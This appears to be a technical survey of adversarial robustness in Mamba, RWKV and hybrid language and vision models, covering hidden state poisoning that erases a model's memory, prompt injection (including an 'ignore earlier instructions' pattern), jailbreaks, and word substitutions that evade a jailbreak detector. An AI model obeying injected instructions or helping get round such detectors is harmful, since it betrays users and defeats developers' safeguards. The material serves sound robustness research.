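# Adversarial and jailbreak robustness of state-space, recurrent and hybrid models

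## How recurrent and hybrid models work, and what counts as an attack

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct or safe output when someone has designed the input to make it fail. Most research on it covers convolutional networks for images and transformers for language. State-space, recurrent and hybrid models are a smaller, newer group. A transformer keeps a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) it has processed. A recurrent layer uses each token to update a fixed-size set of numbers, called its hidden state, and then discards the token. Mamba and RWKV use such layers throughout, while hybrids such as AI21 Labs' Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0 combine them with a transformer's attention layers.

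Companies build these models because they are cheap to run on long inputs, but the design that saves money also creates a security risk. A recurrent layer loses whatever it does not keep in its state, so an input that damages the state damages the layer's only record of what came before. Whether this makes the models easier or harder to attack than transformers depends a good deal on how the state changes from one token to the next.

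### From a growing cache to a fixed state

An attention layer turns each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, write the output at position t as

o_t = Σ exp(q_t · k_i) v_i / Σ exp(q_t · k_i), with both sums running over all tokens i up to t.

An attention layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. It must therefore keep every key and value in memory, in a "key-value cache" that grows with each token. According to the technical report *Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, AI21, 2024), the cache at a context of 256,000 tokens takes 80 GB for the transformer LLaMA-3.1 70B and 9 GB for Jamba-1.5-Large, a hybrid with far more parameters.

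Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat the choice between attention and recurrence as one about compression. Attention does not compress its context at all, which makes it effective but computationally demanding. A recurrent model needs less computation because its state is finite, but its performance is limited by what that state has retained.

A small change to the attention formula leads from one design to the other. If the exponential gives way to a plain product of query and key, and the division goes, the query can move outside the sum. What remains inside is a running total that the layer can update token by token:

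S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t, and o_t = q_t S_t.

This is linear attention, and S_t is a hidden state in the form of a matrix. Its weakness is that it never removes anything from the state, so old contents shrink only as a proportion of a growing total. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* that a state of limited size must eventually mix its stored values together. Later designs therefore add a way to forget, and they differ mostly in what controls the forgetting.

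### The recurrence in Mamba

A state-space model (SSM) updates its hidden state by a linear recurrence and reads its output from that state:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

Here x_t is the input at token t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. Mamba runs this recurrence separately for each channel, meaning each coordinate of the vector that represents a token. With D channels and N numbers of state per channel, a layer's state has D × N numbers, regardless of how many tokens it has processed.

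The matrix A is diagonal, with negative entries that stay fixed once training ends. The step size Δ_t is a positive number that the layer computes from the current token. Each entry of A_t therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it is the fraction of the old state that survives the step. A large Δ_t clears the state and puts the current input in its place; a small one preserves the state and lets the input pass almost without trace. B_t controls how strongly the input enters each of the N state entries, and C_t controls how much of each entry reaches the output. Both also depend on the current token. (In the exact formula Δ_t scales the write as well as the decay, so a token that clears the state also writes itself in strongly.)

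Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number of state, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence becomes the gate of an older recurrent network:

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t,

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and 1 − g_t equals exp(−Δ_t). With Δ_t = 0.1 the layer keeps 90% of the old state and mixes in 10% of the new input. With Δ_t = 5 it keeps less than 1%. Over a run of tokens the surviving fractions multiply, so a hundred tokens at Δ = 0.01 leave 37% of what was there before, and one token at Δ = 5 does far more damage than all hundred.

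State entries also decay at different rates. Mamba by default initializes A to −1, −2, −3 and so on, so at Δ = 0.1 the first entry retains 90% of its value per token and the tenth only 37%. Training then changes these values of A.

Earlier SSMs used the same Δ, B and C for every token. Gu and Dao call their version selective because the input sets these quantities. They tested it on selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce marked tokens that appear at irregular intervals among filler. Accuracy was 18.3% with a fixed layer of the older S4 type and 97.0% with a selective layer in the same network. Much of Mamba's ability with text thus comes from selectivity. Selectivity also lets a single token erase the state, because the mechanism that skips filler can also clear it.

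### Mamba-2, RWKV and gated linear attention

The table compares five designs, following a longer comparison by Peng and colleagues. Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Design | State update | What controls forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | s_t = e^(−w) ⊙ s_(t−1) + e^(k_t) ⊙ v_t | A learned rate per channel, the same for every token |
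| Mamba | h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + B_t x_t | The current token, with a separate rate for each state entry |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_tᵀ k_t | The current token, with one number per head |
| RWKV-6 and gated linear attention | S_t = S_(t−1) diag(w_t) + v_tᵀ k_t | The current token, with one number per key channel |
| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t−1) (diag(w_t) − κ_tᵀ(a_t ⊙ κ_t)) + v_tᵀ k_t | As in RWKV-6, plus removal of what the state holds at one key |

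Mamba-2 simplifies the decay to a single number a_t per head, a group of channels that share one recurrence. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) reports that this slightly reduces expressive power but lets training run two to eight times faster than with Mamba's own routine, with a state that can be eight times as large or more. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes two other parts of a Mamba-2 layer, a short local memory that feeds the state update and an input-dependent gate at the output.

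Dao and Gu also show that a Mamba-2 layer is equivalent to attention without the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights summing to one) and with an extra factor. The weight that position i gives to an earlier token j is multiplied by a_i × … × a_(j+1), the product of the decay factors in between. Ordinary attention has no such product. If an attacker inserts a token between j and i in a left-to-right transformer, that token can take weight away from j in the average, but it cannot alter the key and value already stored for j. In Mamba-2, the inserted token can shrink j's contribution to every later position through its own decay factor.

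RWKV arrived at a similar design by starting from linear attention. RWKV-4 keeps a decaying weighted sum of past values and divides it by the sum of the weights. Its decay rate is fixed after training, so no input can make it forget faster, although a token with a very large key can still dominate the average. RWKV-5 enlarged the state to a matrix, and RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the input. Gated linear attention, from Yang and colleagues, has the same form of update as RWKV-6 but favours slow forgetting by taking the sixteenth root of the gate, which turns a raw value of 0.5 into about 0.96.

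Decay lowers everything stored in a channel together. RWKV-7 adds a "delta rule", which subtracts part of the value stored at one particular key before the layer writes a new one. It also restricts the decay factor to values above exp(−e^(−0.5)), roughly 0.55, to keep training stable. One token can therefore remove at most about 45% of a channel through decay. This limit incidentally gives some protection against sudden erasure, but six tokens with maximum decay in a row would leave under 3%, and the delta rule removes more.

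Recurrent models differ considerably in how much control an attacker has over forgetting. A result on Mamba applies fairly directly to Mamba-2, because in both models the input controls the decay, but extending it to RWKV-4 requires a new argument.

### Hybrids and their layer counts

A hybrid interleaves recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Jamba-1.5-Large has nine blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers, so 63 of its 72 layers are Mamba. Its developers also tried Mamba-2 and found that the original Mamba worked better in combination with attention. They suspect that a larger recurrent state matters less when attention layers in between can gather information from the whole context.

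IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids go further towards recurrence, with 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers in each of the three models (H-Micro, H-Tiny and H-Small), according to the *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* model card. The family also includes Granite-4.0-Micro, a conventional transformer with 40 attention layers. In the release announcement, *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann write that the Mamba-2 layers process global context and the attention layers then parse local context in more detail, which differs from the role the Jamba Team proposes for attention.

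The disagreement matters for robustness. If attention in a hybrid does retrieve from the whole context, it provides a second record that an attack on the recurrent state cannot reach, because keys and values cached before the hostile text stay as they were. This protection is limited, since each attention layer works on the output of the recurrent layers beneath it. A corrupted state therefore affects everything cached from then on, as well as the queries used to retrieve the earlier material. The Granite hybrids also depend on their recurrent layers for word order, because they have no positional encoding, the signal that gives attention each token's position. Neither company tested these accounts under attack.

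Among current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the largest hybrids are much bigger than the pure recurrent models. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, describe Jamba, with up to 398 billion parameters, as the largest Mamba-based hybrid family in the literature. They test Jamba-1.7-Mini, which has 52 billion parameters, and Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia hybrid built with Mamba-2 layers. They also list Zamba, Samba, Hymba and BlackMamba as hybrids. The pure recurrent Mamba model in their experiments has 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest RWKV-7 model that Peng and colleagues released has 2.9 billion.

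### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim of robustness means little unless we know what information the attacker has and what they may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box attacks are realistic for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights. Le Mercier and colleagues compare their black-box attacker, who writes the hostile text by hand, to an average chatbot user, and their white-box attacker to a member of an open-source community or a company's internal test team.

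The same authors describe one of their searches as black-box, but its scoring function uses the hidden state of the model's first layer, which a chatbot user cannot access. In the usual sense of the terms, the search needs at least partial white-box access.

**Small pixel changes.** The classic adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker has a budget ε, the most by which any pixel may move; a common choice is 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Projected gradient descent, the standard white-box method, repeats three steps:

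1. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel.
2. Move each pixel a small distance in the direction that increases the error.
3. Bring back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range.

The attacker usually runs this loop for ten or more rounds. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or adversarial examples may exist but the gradients are too uninformative for the attack to find them, which is called gradient masking. Gradient masking is a particular concern with recurrent layers, because the gradient for an early input is multiplied by the same decay factors as the input itself and can become very small. A convincing test therefore includes an adaptive attack, designed for the particular model or defence.

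In an **adversarial patch** attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but the budget limits the changes to a small area, such as a sticker on a road sign. Patches suit a physical attacker, who can place an object in a scene but cannot adjust every pixel the camera records.

**Optimised text.** Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change text in arbitrarily small steps. An attacker with gradients can use them to rank possible token substitutions, then try the most promising and keep the best. Without gradients, an attacker can try random candidates and compare their scores. The resulting strings often look like nonsense, which makes them easier to filter than fluent sentences.

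Besides eliciting wrong or forbidden answers, an attack can aim to make a recurrent model lose information it read earlier. A short text that does this is called a hidden state poisoning attack (HiSPA). It can be an optimised string or ordinary language, and it is the only attack discussed here that targets the recurrent design itself.

**Prompt injection.** A language model often works on material that its user did not write, such as a web page or a scientific paper. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. The victim is usually the user. A typical injection tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then makes the attacker's request, such as asking for a password.

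In a **jailbreak**, the attacker is the user, who looks for a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The user may try role play, a false justification or an optimised suffix, or may simply keep asking.

For all of these the usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts.

An attack's success rate depends on which attempts are included and what counts as a success. With image classifiers, researchers commonly leave out images that the model already got wrong before the attack. With jailbreaks, a judge must decide whether each answer counts as compliance, and a strict judge and a lenient one can give very different rates for the same answers. The number of tries also matters. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with twenty tries has about a 64% chance (1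 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Two studies that report a "success rate" may therefore be measuring different quantities, whatever the architecture.

### Why a jailbreak needs a model that refuses

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. If asked how to pick a lock, it may produce instructions, a list of similar questions, or an argument between forum users, depending on which continuation its training data makes likely. Developers then train the base model on examples of instructions and good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning, to produce an instruction-tuned model. The model usually learns to refuse requests during this later training.

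Most of the pure recurrent models that researchers can download have had no safety training. Peng and colleagues list as a limitation of RWKV-7 that every model in their release is a base model, with neither instruction tuning nor training on human preferences. The same is true of Mamba-2.8b and of Pythia-2.8b, the transformer that Le Mercier and colleagues pair with it. Such models have no trained refusal to overcome, so getting harmful text from them is not a jailbreak in the strict sense. Researchers can still measure how often they comply, but comparing that rate with an instruction-tuned transformer's would mainly show the effect of safety training rather than of architecture.

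Among the hybrids, by contrast, the Jamba-1.5 models went through supervised fine-tuning, much of it on synthetic data. IBM released Granite 4.0 in base and instruction-tuned versions, and trained the instruction-tuned ones using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model merging (combining the weights of several trained models). Jailbreak tests make sense on these tuned models, though Jamba's and Granite's refusals come from different training recipes.

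The other attacks apply to base models to varying degrees. Hidden-state poisoning has a clear test on a base Mamba model, which is whether the model can still answer a question about what it read. Prompt injection is harder to test. A base model that ignores an injected command may have resisted it or may just be poor at following instructions in general, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show which.

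## How an input change passes through a recurrent state

A change to one token can affect a recurrent layer's later output in two ways. It can add an error to the hidden state, and that error fades as the layer processes more tokens. In a selective model, it can also change how much of the existing state the layer keeps, and the layer does not recover information erased this way. This difference appears even when the state is a single number.

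### A state of one number

One example is the recurrence h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t, in which the decay is fixed. If an attacker adds 1 to a single input, the state is off by 1 at that step, by 0.9 at the next and by 0.81 at the one after. After 50 steps the error is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5% of its original size. If the attacker adds 1 to every input, the errors accumulate, but their sum, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, never exceeds 10.

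In Mamba, the input determines how quickly the state decays. With A = −1, the layer keeps 99% of its state after an ordinary token with Δ = 0.01, but only exp(−5), about 0.7%, after one with Δ = 5. Decay still damps noise, but anyone who writes the input can now choose what the layer erases.

Suppose the state holds 1, neither token writes anything, and the attacker replaces an ordinary token with the erasing one. The state drops to 0.007 instead of 0.99, a gap of 0.98 between the attacked run and the clean one. Fifty more ordinary tokens shrink that gap to 0.60, but only because the clean state decays too. The attacked state is still less than 1% of the clean one. A proof that gaps between two runs shrink over time therefore does not rule out erasure.

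### A bound on the output error

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, analyse how such errors add up over a whole sequence. They take one channel with inputs u_1 to u_L and add a perturbation ε_t to each, with mean μ and mean square at most M. If H is the matrix of weights that link each input to each later output, then y = Hu and the output error is Hε. Each entry of H is a write weight, times the decay factors in between, times a read-out weight. Their theorem places the expected total squared error between two limits:

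c₁ μ² Σ_j (Π_(i<j) |λ_i^min|) (C_j B_j)² ≤ E‖y′ − y‖² ≤ c₂ M Σ_j (Π_(i<j) |λ_i^max|) (C_j B_j)²

Here λ_i^min and λ_i^max are the smallest and largest decay factors at step i, B_j and C_j are the write and read-out weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the model's weights.

Qi and colleagues conclude that in SSMs with fixed parameters, such as S4, the lower limit on the error is positive and grows with sequence length. Adversarial training therefore cannot remove the error, although the upper limit keeps it from growing without bound. Mamba is not subject to this fixed lower limit because its parameters depend on the input, but Qi and colleagues argue that its upper limit may become almost infinite for the same reason.

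The argument about fixed-parameter models assumes conditions that a real attack may not meet. The lower limit contains μ², so it is zero for any perturbation that averages to zero. The limit also depends on the weights, so training can lower it by shrinking B and C, though this also weakens the response to genuine input.

The formula can also fail when the state has more than one number. For example, if a state has two numbers with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, both written with weight 1 and read out with weights 1 and −1, then CB = 0 and the upper limit is zero. Yet one step after a disturbance of size 1, the output is off by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The models in the experiments had states of 32 or 64 numbers. It is still true that the output error depends on B, C and the decay factors, and that errors from many tokens can accumulate.

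For Mamba the proof leaves out the most important route. It uses the same matrix H for the clean and the attacked input, but in a selective model a changed input produces a changed matrix H′. The true error is

H′ε + (H′ − H)u.

The term (H′ − H)u is the harm done to genuine input when the attacker alters Δ, B or C. The theorem does not cover this term, which includes erasure.

Mamba's write weight goes to zero as Δ approaches zero, which undercuts the argument for unlimited growth. Qi and colleagues point out that the weight contains the inverse of ΔA, which becomes infinite in that limit, but the formula also multiplies this inverse by two factors that shrink with Δ. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the inverse has size 1,000 and the other two factors are each about 0.001, so the write weight is about 0.001. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective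 State Space Models*, write the weight as (1 − exp(−λΔ))B/λ, where λ is the size of the entry of A. This expression also goes to zero with Δ.

Large steps are a more likely source of growth. Humphries and Midgley note that the released Mamba code uses a simpler write weight, ΔB. In the one-number example, this weight would multiply the input of a token with Δ = 5 by 5, while the exact formula would multiply it by 0.99.

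Qi and colleagues have direct evidence that errors grow inside Mamba. They compared the internal features of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images before and after each component of their adversarially trained networks. The SSM component increased the difference in every model. In one of the two Mamba networks, the increase was more than fortyfold, far larger than in the fixed-parameter models. The measurement does not separate the effects of B, C and Δ.

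### Adversarial training on small classifiers

These networks came from a larger experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained five designs to test whether adversarial training works for SSMs. S4, DSS and S5 have fixed parameters, Mamba is selective, and Mega combines a simple fixed-parameter SSM with attention. The networks had two layers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and four for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), all with a width of 128. Each network read an image as a sequence of pixels, 784 for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10.

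The two main training methods were PGD-AT, which trains on images attacked by projected gradient descent (PGD), and TRADES, which also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8 of 255 levels) on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger suite of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

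The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD attack on the test set. Choosing checkpoints on the test set makes all the PGD figures somewhat optimistic.

| Model | Standard training: clean | PGD-AT: clean | PGD-AT: PGD | PGD-AT: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: PGD | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
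| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

After standard training, every model had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised this to roughly 27–33% for the four models without attention, but lowered their clean accuracy by 11 to 16 points. S5 did worst on most measures. It was also the only design whose layers contained just an SSM and normalisation, while S4, DSS and Mamba had extra linear layers. In the feature comparison, linear layers reduced the difference that the SSM had amplified.

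Mega lost less clean accuracy and did best against PGD under both methods. Qi and colleagues write that it also did best against AutoAttack, but their own figures support this only for TRADES. Under PGD-AT Mega had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the five, and Mamba had the highest. (Mega did lead against AutoAttack with both of the cheaper training methods they tried, FreeAT and YOPO.)

The MNIST results give more reason for caution. After PGD-AT, every model scored above 99.8% against PGD but below 1% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 37% to 97%, so every model did better on images attacked with PGD than on clean ones, which means the models had learned to recognise the attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that MNIST contains too little information to stop PGD-AT from fitting spurious features, and that TRADES avoids this. It did for S4 and DSS, which kept 89% accuracy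 under AutoAttack, but Mamba kept only 53%, and Mega fell from 99% under PGD to 11% under AutoAttack. Mega's large gap suggests gradient masking, though the study presents it as the most robust model.

Attention also brought robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images stalls or falls. Mega, trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, reached its best PGD accuracy of 40.5% at epoch 39 but fell to 30.7% by the final epoch, 180. By then, its accuracy was over 40 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. The feature comparison suggests that attention is the source. After PGD-AT, Mega's attention component reduced the difference between clean and attacked features by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images. Mamba also overfitted under TRADES, with a gap of more than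 20 points, so attention is not the only possible cause.

### Adaptive scaling

Qi and colleagues think attention helps because it can rescale the SSM's output according to what the output contains. They tested this by adding a much simpler rescaling step to S4 and DSS. For each output y_k, the step computes

σ(L₁(y_k)) ⊙ y_k + σ(L₂(y_k)),

where L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps and σ is a standard activation function: ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The left-hand term can turn each channel up or down, and the right-hand term shifts the result. Unlike attention, the step looks at one position at a time.

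With TRADES and ReLU, the accuracy of DSS rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack, level with Mega. It also showed little robust overfitting. S4 improved by a similar amount. The benefit was less reliable with PGD-AT, where the ReLU version of DSS gained three points against PGD but lost three against AutoAttack, from 31.7% to 28.5%, although the sigmoid and tanh versions gained about two. With PGD-AT on MNIST, AutoAttack accuracy stayed below 1% even with the added step. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, all gains against AutoAttack were below one point.

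These experiments are a reasonable guide to how small SSM classifiers respond to adversarial training, but they don't show how SSMs compare with transformers or convolutional networks, because the study includes neither. The effect of attention is also uncertain, because Mega differs from S4 and DSS in its SSM and feed-forward layers too. The networks are tiny, and the best reached only 79% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The results don't apply directly to language models, where an attacker replaces whole tokens.

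### What the Lyapunov result covers

Developers often run and fine-tune models in mixed precision, storing many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which introduces a small rounding error at every step. In some recurrent networks, these errors grow exponentially. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that they do not grow exponentially inside a Mamba layer.

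Their proof uses the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which two nearby states of a system move apart:

λ_max = lim (1/T) log ‖Π_t ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1)‖ as T grows.

If the Lyapunov exponent is positive, small differences grow exponentially. In Mamba, each derivative is exp(Δ_t A), so the product of the derivatives is the exponential of a sum, and the Lyapunov exponent is an entry of A times the average step size. The entries of A are negative and the step sizes are positive, so the Lyapunov exponent cannot be positive.

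Halloran and colleagues then measured how much changing the numerical precision changes a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Without fine-tuning, the two were about equally sensitive. The average score changed by 0.10 points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia in one 16-bit format (FP16), and by 0.48 and 0.41 in another (BF16). After fine-tuning, Mamba's score changed less than Pythia's, by 0.10 points against 0.14 in FP16 and 0.18 against 0.28 in BF16. Some of the fine-tuning runs also used a method that trains only a small number of added weights. This is evidence that Mamba tolerates rounding errors, but it doesn't show how Mamba responds to errors chosen to do damage.

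The proof also does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Humphries and Midgley observe that it holds Δ, B and C at their original values, whereas changing a token changes all three. Erasing the memory also lowers the exponent, so the layer counts as more stable. In the one-number example, a text of ordinary tokens with Δ = 0.01 has an exponent of −0.01. If every hundredth token has Δ = 5 instead, each of those tokens wipes the memory, but the average step size rises to about 0.06 and the exponent falls to −0.06.

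The theorem also concerns a long-run rate within a single layer. It sets no useful limit on how much one token can immediately change the state, or on what happens when the altered output passes through dozens of further layers. Halloran and colleagues list adversarial robustness as future work.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a guarantee against every attack input within some budget. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test samples that a model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the chosen budget ε. This share is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget, whereas testing with a particular attack gives only an upper bound.

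Many certificates use a Lipschitz constant, the most by which a model can amplify a change in its input. The recurrence with decay 0.9 has a Lipschitz constant of 10, for the same reason that a steady disturbance of 1 builds up to 10. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for a deep network, but this usually far overstates the true sensitivity. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) instead passes information about sensitivity from each layer to the next, and constructs the weight matrices so that the whole network's Lipschitz constant stays within a limit chosen in advance. The proof requires matrices that stay the same at every step, so it applies to models like S4 but not to Mamba.

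*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses a certifiable S4 layer to detect jailbreak prompts. The detector caught every attack in the test set when the attacker did not adapt to it. When an attacker modified direct requests to evade it, word substitutions found without gradients succeeded 93% of the time, and a gradient-guided attack always succeeded. The certificate covers input changes only up to a given radius, so it does not protect against substitutions that move the input further. A plain logistic regression on averaged Mamba embeddings also separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the detector did, so the recurrent layer's advantage was the certificate.

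Selective models are harder to certify because the input changes the decay. Humphries and Midgley describe an earlier bound by Cao and colleagues that accounts for this, but it grows in proportion to sequence length unless Δ has a positive minimum, and Mamba has no built-in minimum for Δ. In one of Humphries and Midgley's own trained models, the minimum they could guarantee for Δ was about 10⁻²¹, far too small to help.

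Their solution is to compare step sizes by ratio instead of by difference. When Δ is tiny, the layer barely updates its state, so even a doubling of Δ does little harm. Suppose that the clean and attacked step sizes never differ by more than a factor e^ρ, that the value towards which each input pulls the state never exceeds M in size, and that the attack moves this value by at most η. Two runs that start from the same state within that range then stay within

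η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

of each other at every length. With M = 1, η = 0 and step sizes that differ by at most 10%, the gap never exceeds 0.2.

The bound is of little use against erasure. Raising the step size Δ from 0.01 to 5 multiplies it by 500, and the formula then gives a bound of 998, although two states between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2. The bound is below 2 only when the attacker less than doubles Δ.

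The bound also becomes very loose beyond a single recurrence. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data and certified their Mamba blocks one at a time. The certified sensitivities were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times the largest that gradient attacks found. Most of this gap arose because the bounds had to hold for every possible input. When they bounded only small changes around a particular known input, the bound was within 13 times what the attacks achieved. They have not certified a released language model.

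Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, consider a different requirement, that bounded inputs always produce a bounded state. They give a condition that guarantees this for every permitted pattern of selection, which would include patterns an attacker chooses. The guarantee rules out a state that grows without limit, but it doesn't rule out an erased state, because a state close to zero is still bounded.

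### Controllability

In control theory, the attacker's aim of steering the state corresponds to reachability, which is closely related to controllability. *Sparse Mamba* (2024) defines a system as reachable if some sequence of inputs can drive its state from any starting point to any end point in finite time. An attacker can therefore erase the state of a reachable system even when the decay is fixed. Suppose again that two numbers with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5 share one input, and that both hold 1. The inputs −1.4 and then 0.45 bring both to exactly zero. The attacker must know what the state contains to work out those inputs, whereas in a selective layer one token with a large Δ clears the state whatever it contains.

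Work on Mamba has so far treated controllability as an advantage. *Sparse Mamba* arranges the state matrices in a standard form that makes the layer controllable. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) credits this approach with better text prediction, more efficient training and easier manipulation of the hidden state. Easier manipulation may help an attacker as much as a developer. *GHOST* (2026) removes the least important parts of a Mamba-2 state, which it identifies by measuring how much the input history moves each part and how strongly that part affects the output. The parts that score high on both measures would be natural targets for an attack.

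The theory assumes freely chosen numerical inputs, but a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token affects thousands of channels at once. The theory therefore doesn't show that a hostile prompt can put a language model's state wherever the attacker likes. Erasing information is much easier than controlling the state precisely, because the attacker needs only text that produces large step sizes in the channels that hold the information.

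## Attacks on image classifiers built from state-space layers

The parts of an image have no natural order, so a visual SSM has to arrange them in a sequence before a recurrence can process them. The model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a token, and scans the tokens along a fixed path. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224-pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens.

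According to *Mamba in Vision* (Rahman, Tutul and colleagues, 2024), researchers began adapting Mamba to images in early 2024 with two models, VMamba and Vision Mamba (Vim). VMamba scans the grid of image patches four times, forwards and backwards along the rows and along the columns. Vim treats the patches as one flat sequence, scans it in both directions and adds position embeddings to record where each patch was. Later models scan along zigzag, diagonal or spiral paths.

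### Why the scan path matters

The scan path determines how far apart two patches are in the sequence. In a row-by-row scan of the 14 × 14 grid, a patch and the one directly below it are 14 steps apart. If the layer keeps 90% of its state at each step, 23% of what it stored at the upper patch remains at the lower one. In a column-by-column scan the two patches are neighbours, and 90% remains. Scanning in several directions therefore gives each patch a short route to the patches around it.

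How much an attacker can gain from one patch depends on where the patch falls in the scan order. If the attacker paints a patch that produces a very large step size Δ, the layer erases its state there, and nothing before the patch in that scan can reach anything after it. A patch near the centre of the grid lies between about half of all pairs of patches, in both the row scan and the column scan. The patch in the top left corner lies between none, because every scan starts or ends there.

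In VMamba, information can also bypass a break in the scan. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) describes residual connections, which carry each patch's features past the SSM unchanged, and a final step that averages the features of all positions before classification. An attacker who controls only the end of a scan therefore doesn't control the classification. Attackers could also rotate the image, which *Partial Ring Scan* (2026) notes changes which patches are adjacent along a fixed scan path.

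### Small changes across the whole image

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) tests attacks on the tiny, small and base sizes of VMamba, including two versions of the base model. The images come from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The main baseline is Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and, like VMamba, processes the image at several scales. The paper also tests ViT, the original vision transformer, and DeiT, a version of ViT that needs less training data and computation.

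They used two white-box attacks that may change every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J),

where J is the model's error and ε is the budget. The other attack was PGD with five steps of 0.5/255.

VMamba was more accurate than Swin under attack at every model size. Under PGD, tiny VMamba kept 28.3% accuracy and tiny Swin 7.3%, although both classified over 81% of clean images correctly. VMamba's lead under PGD fell from 21.0 points for the tiny models to 16.2 for the small ones and 12.2 for the base ones. Under FGSM, it fell from 14.8 points to 7.5 and then 4.1. Swin gained a lot from size, while base VMamba did no better under PGD than small VMamba.

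Vim also did well. Its small version had 36.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.4% for small DeiT. A variant that takes a patch every 8 pixels instead of every 16, giving 729 overlapping patches, had 41.4%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024, later a CVPR 2025 workshop paper) compared VMamba and MambaVision, a hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers, with Swin, ViT and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, tiny VMamba kept 42.9% accuracy and tiny Swin 28.9%. Small VMamba and small Swin were almost equal, and base Swin did better than base VMamba, at 54.8% against 51.2%.

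Those FGSM scores are a poor measure of the models' robustness. With the same budget, 20 steps of PGD removed nearly all accuracy from every model. Even at 1/255, PGD reduced tiny VMamba's accuracy to 24.0%, lower than FGSM did with eight times the budget. FGSM mostly measures how well one gradient predicts the effect of a large change, so a model can score well because its gradients predict that effect badly.

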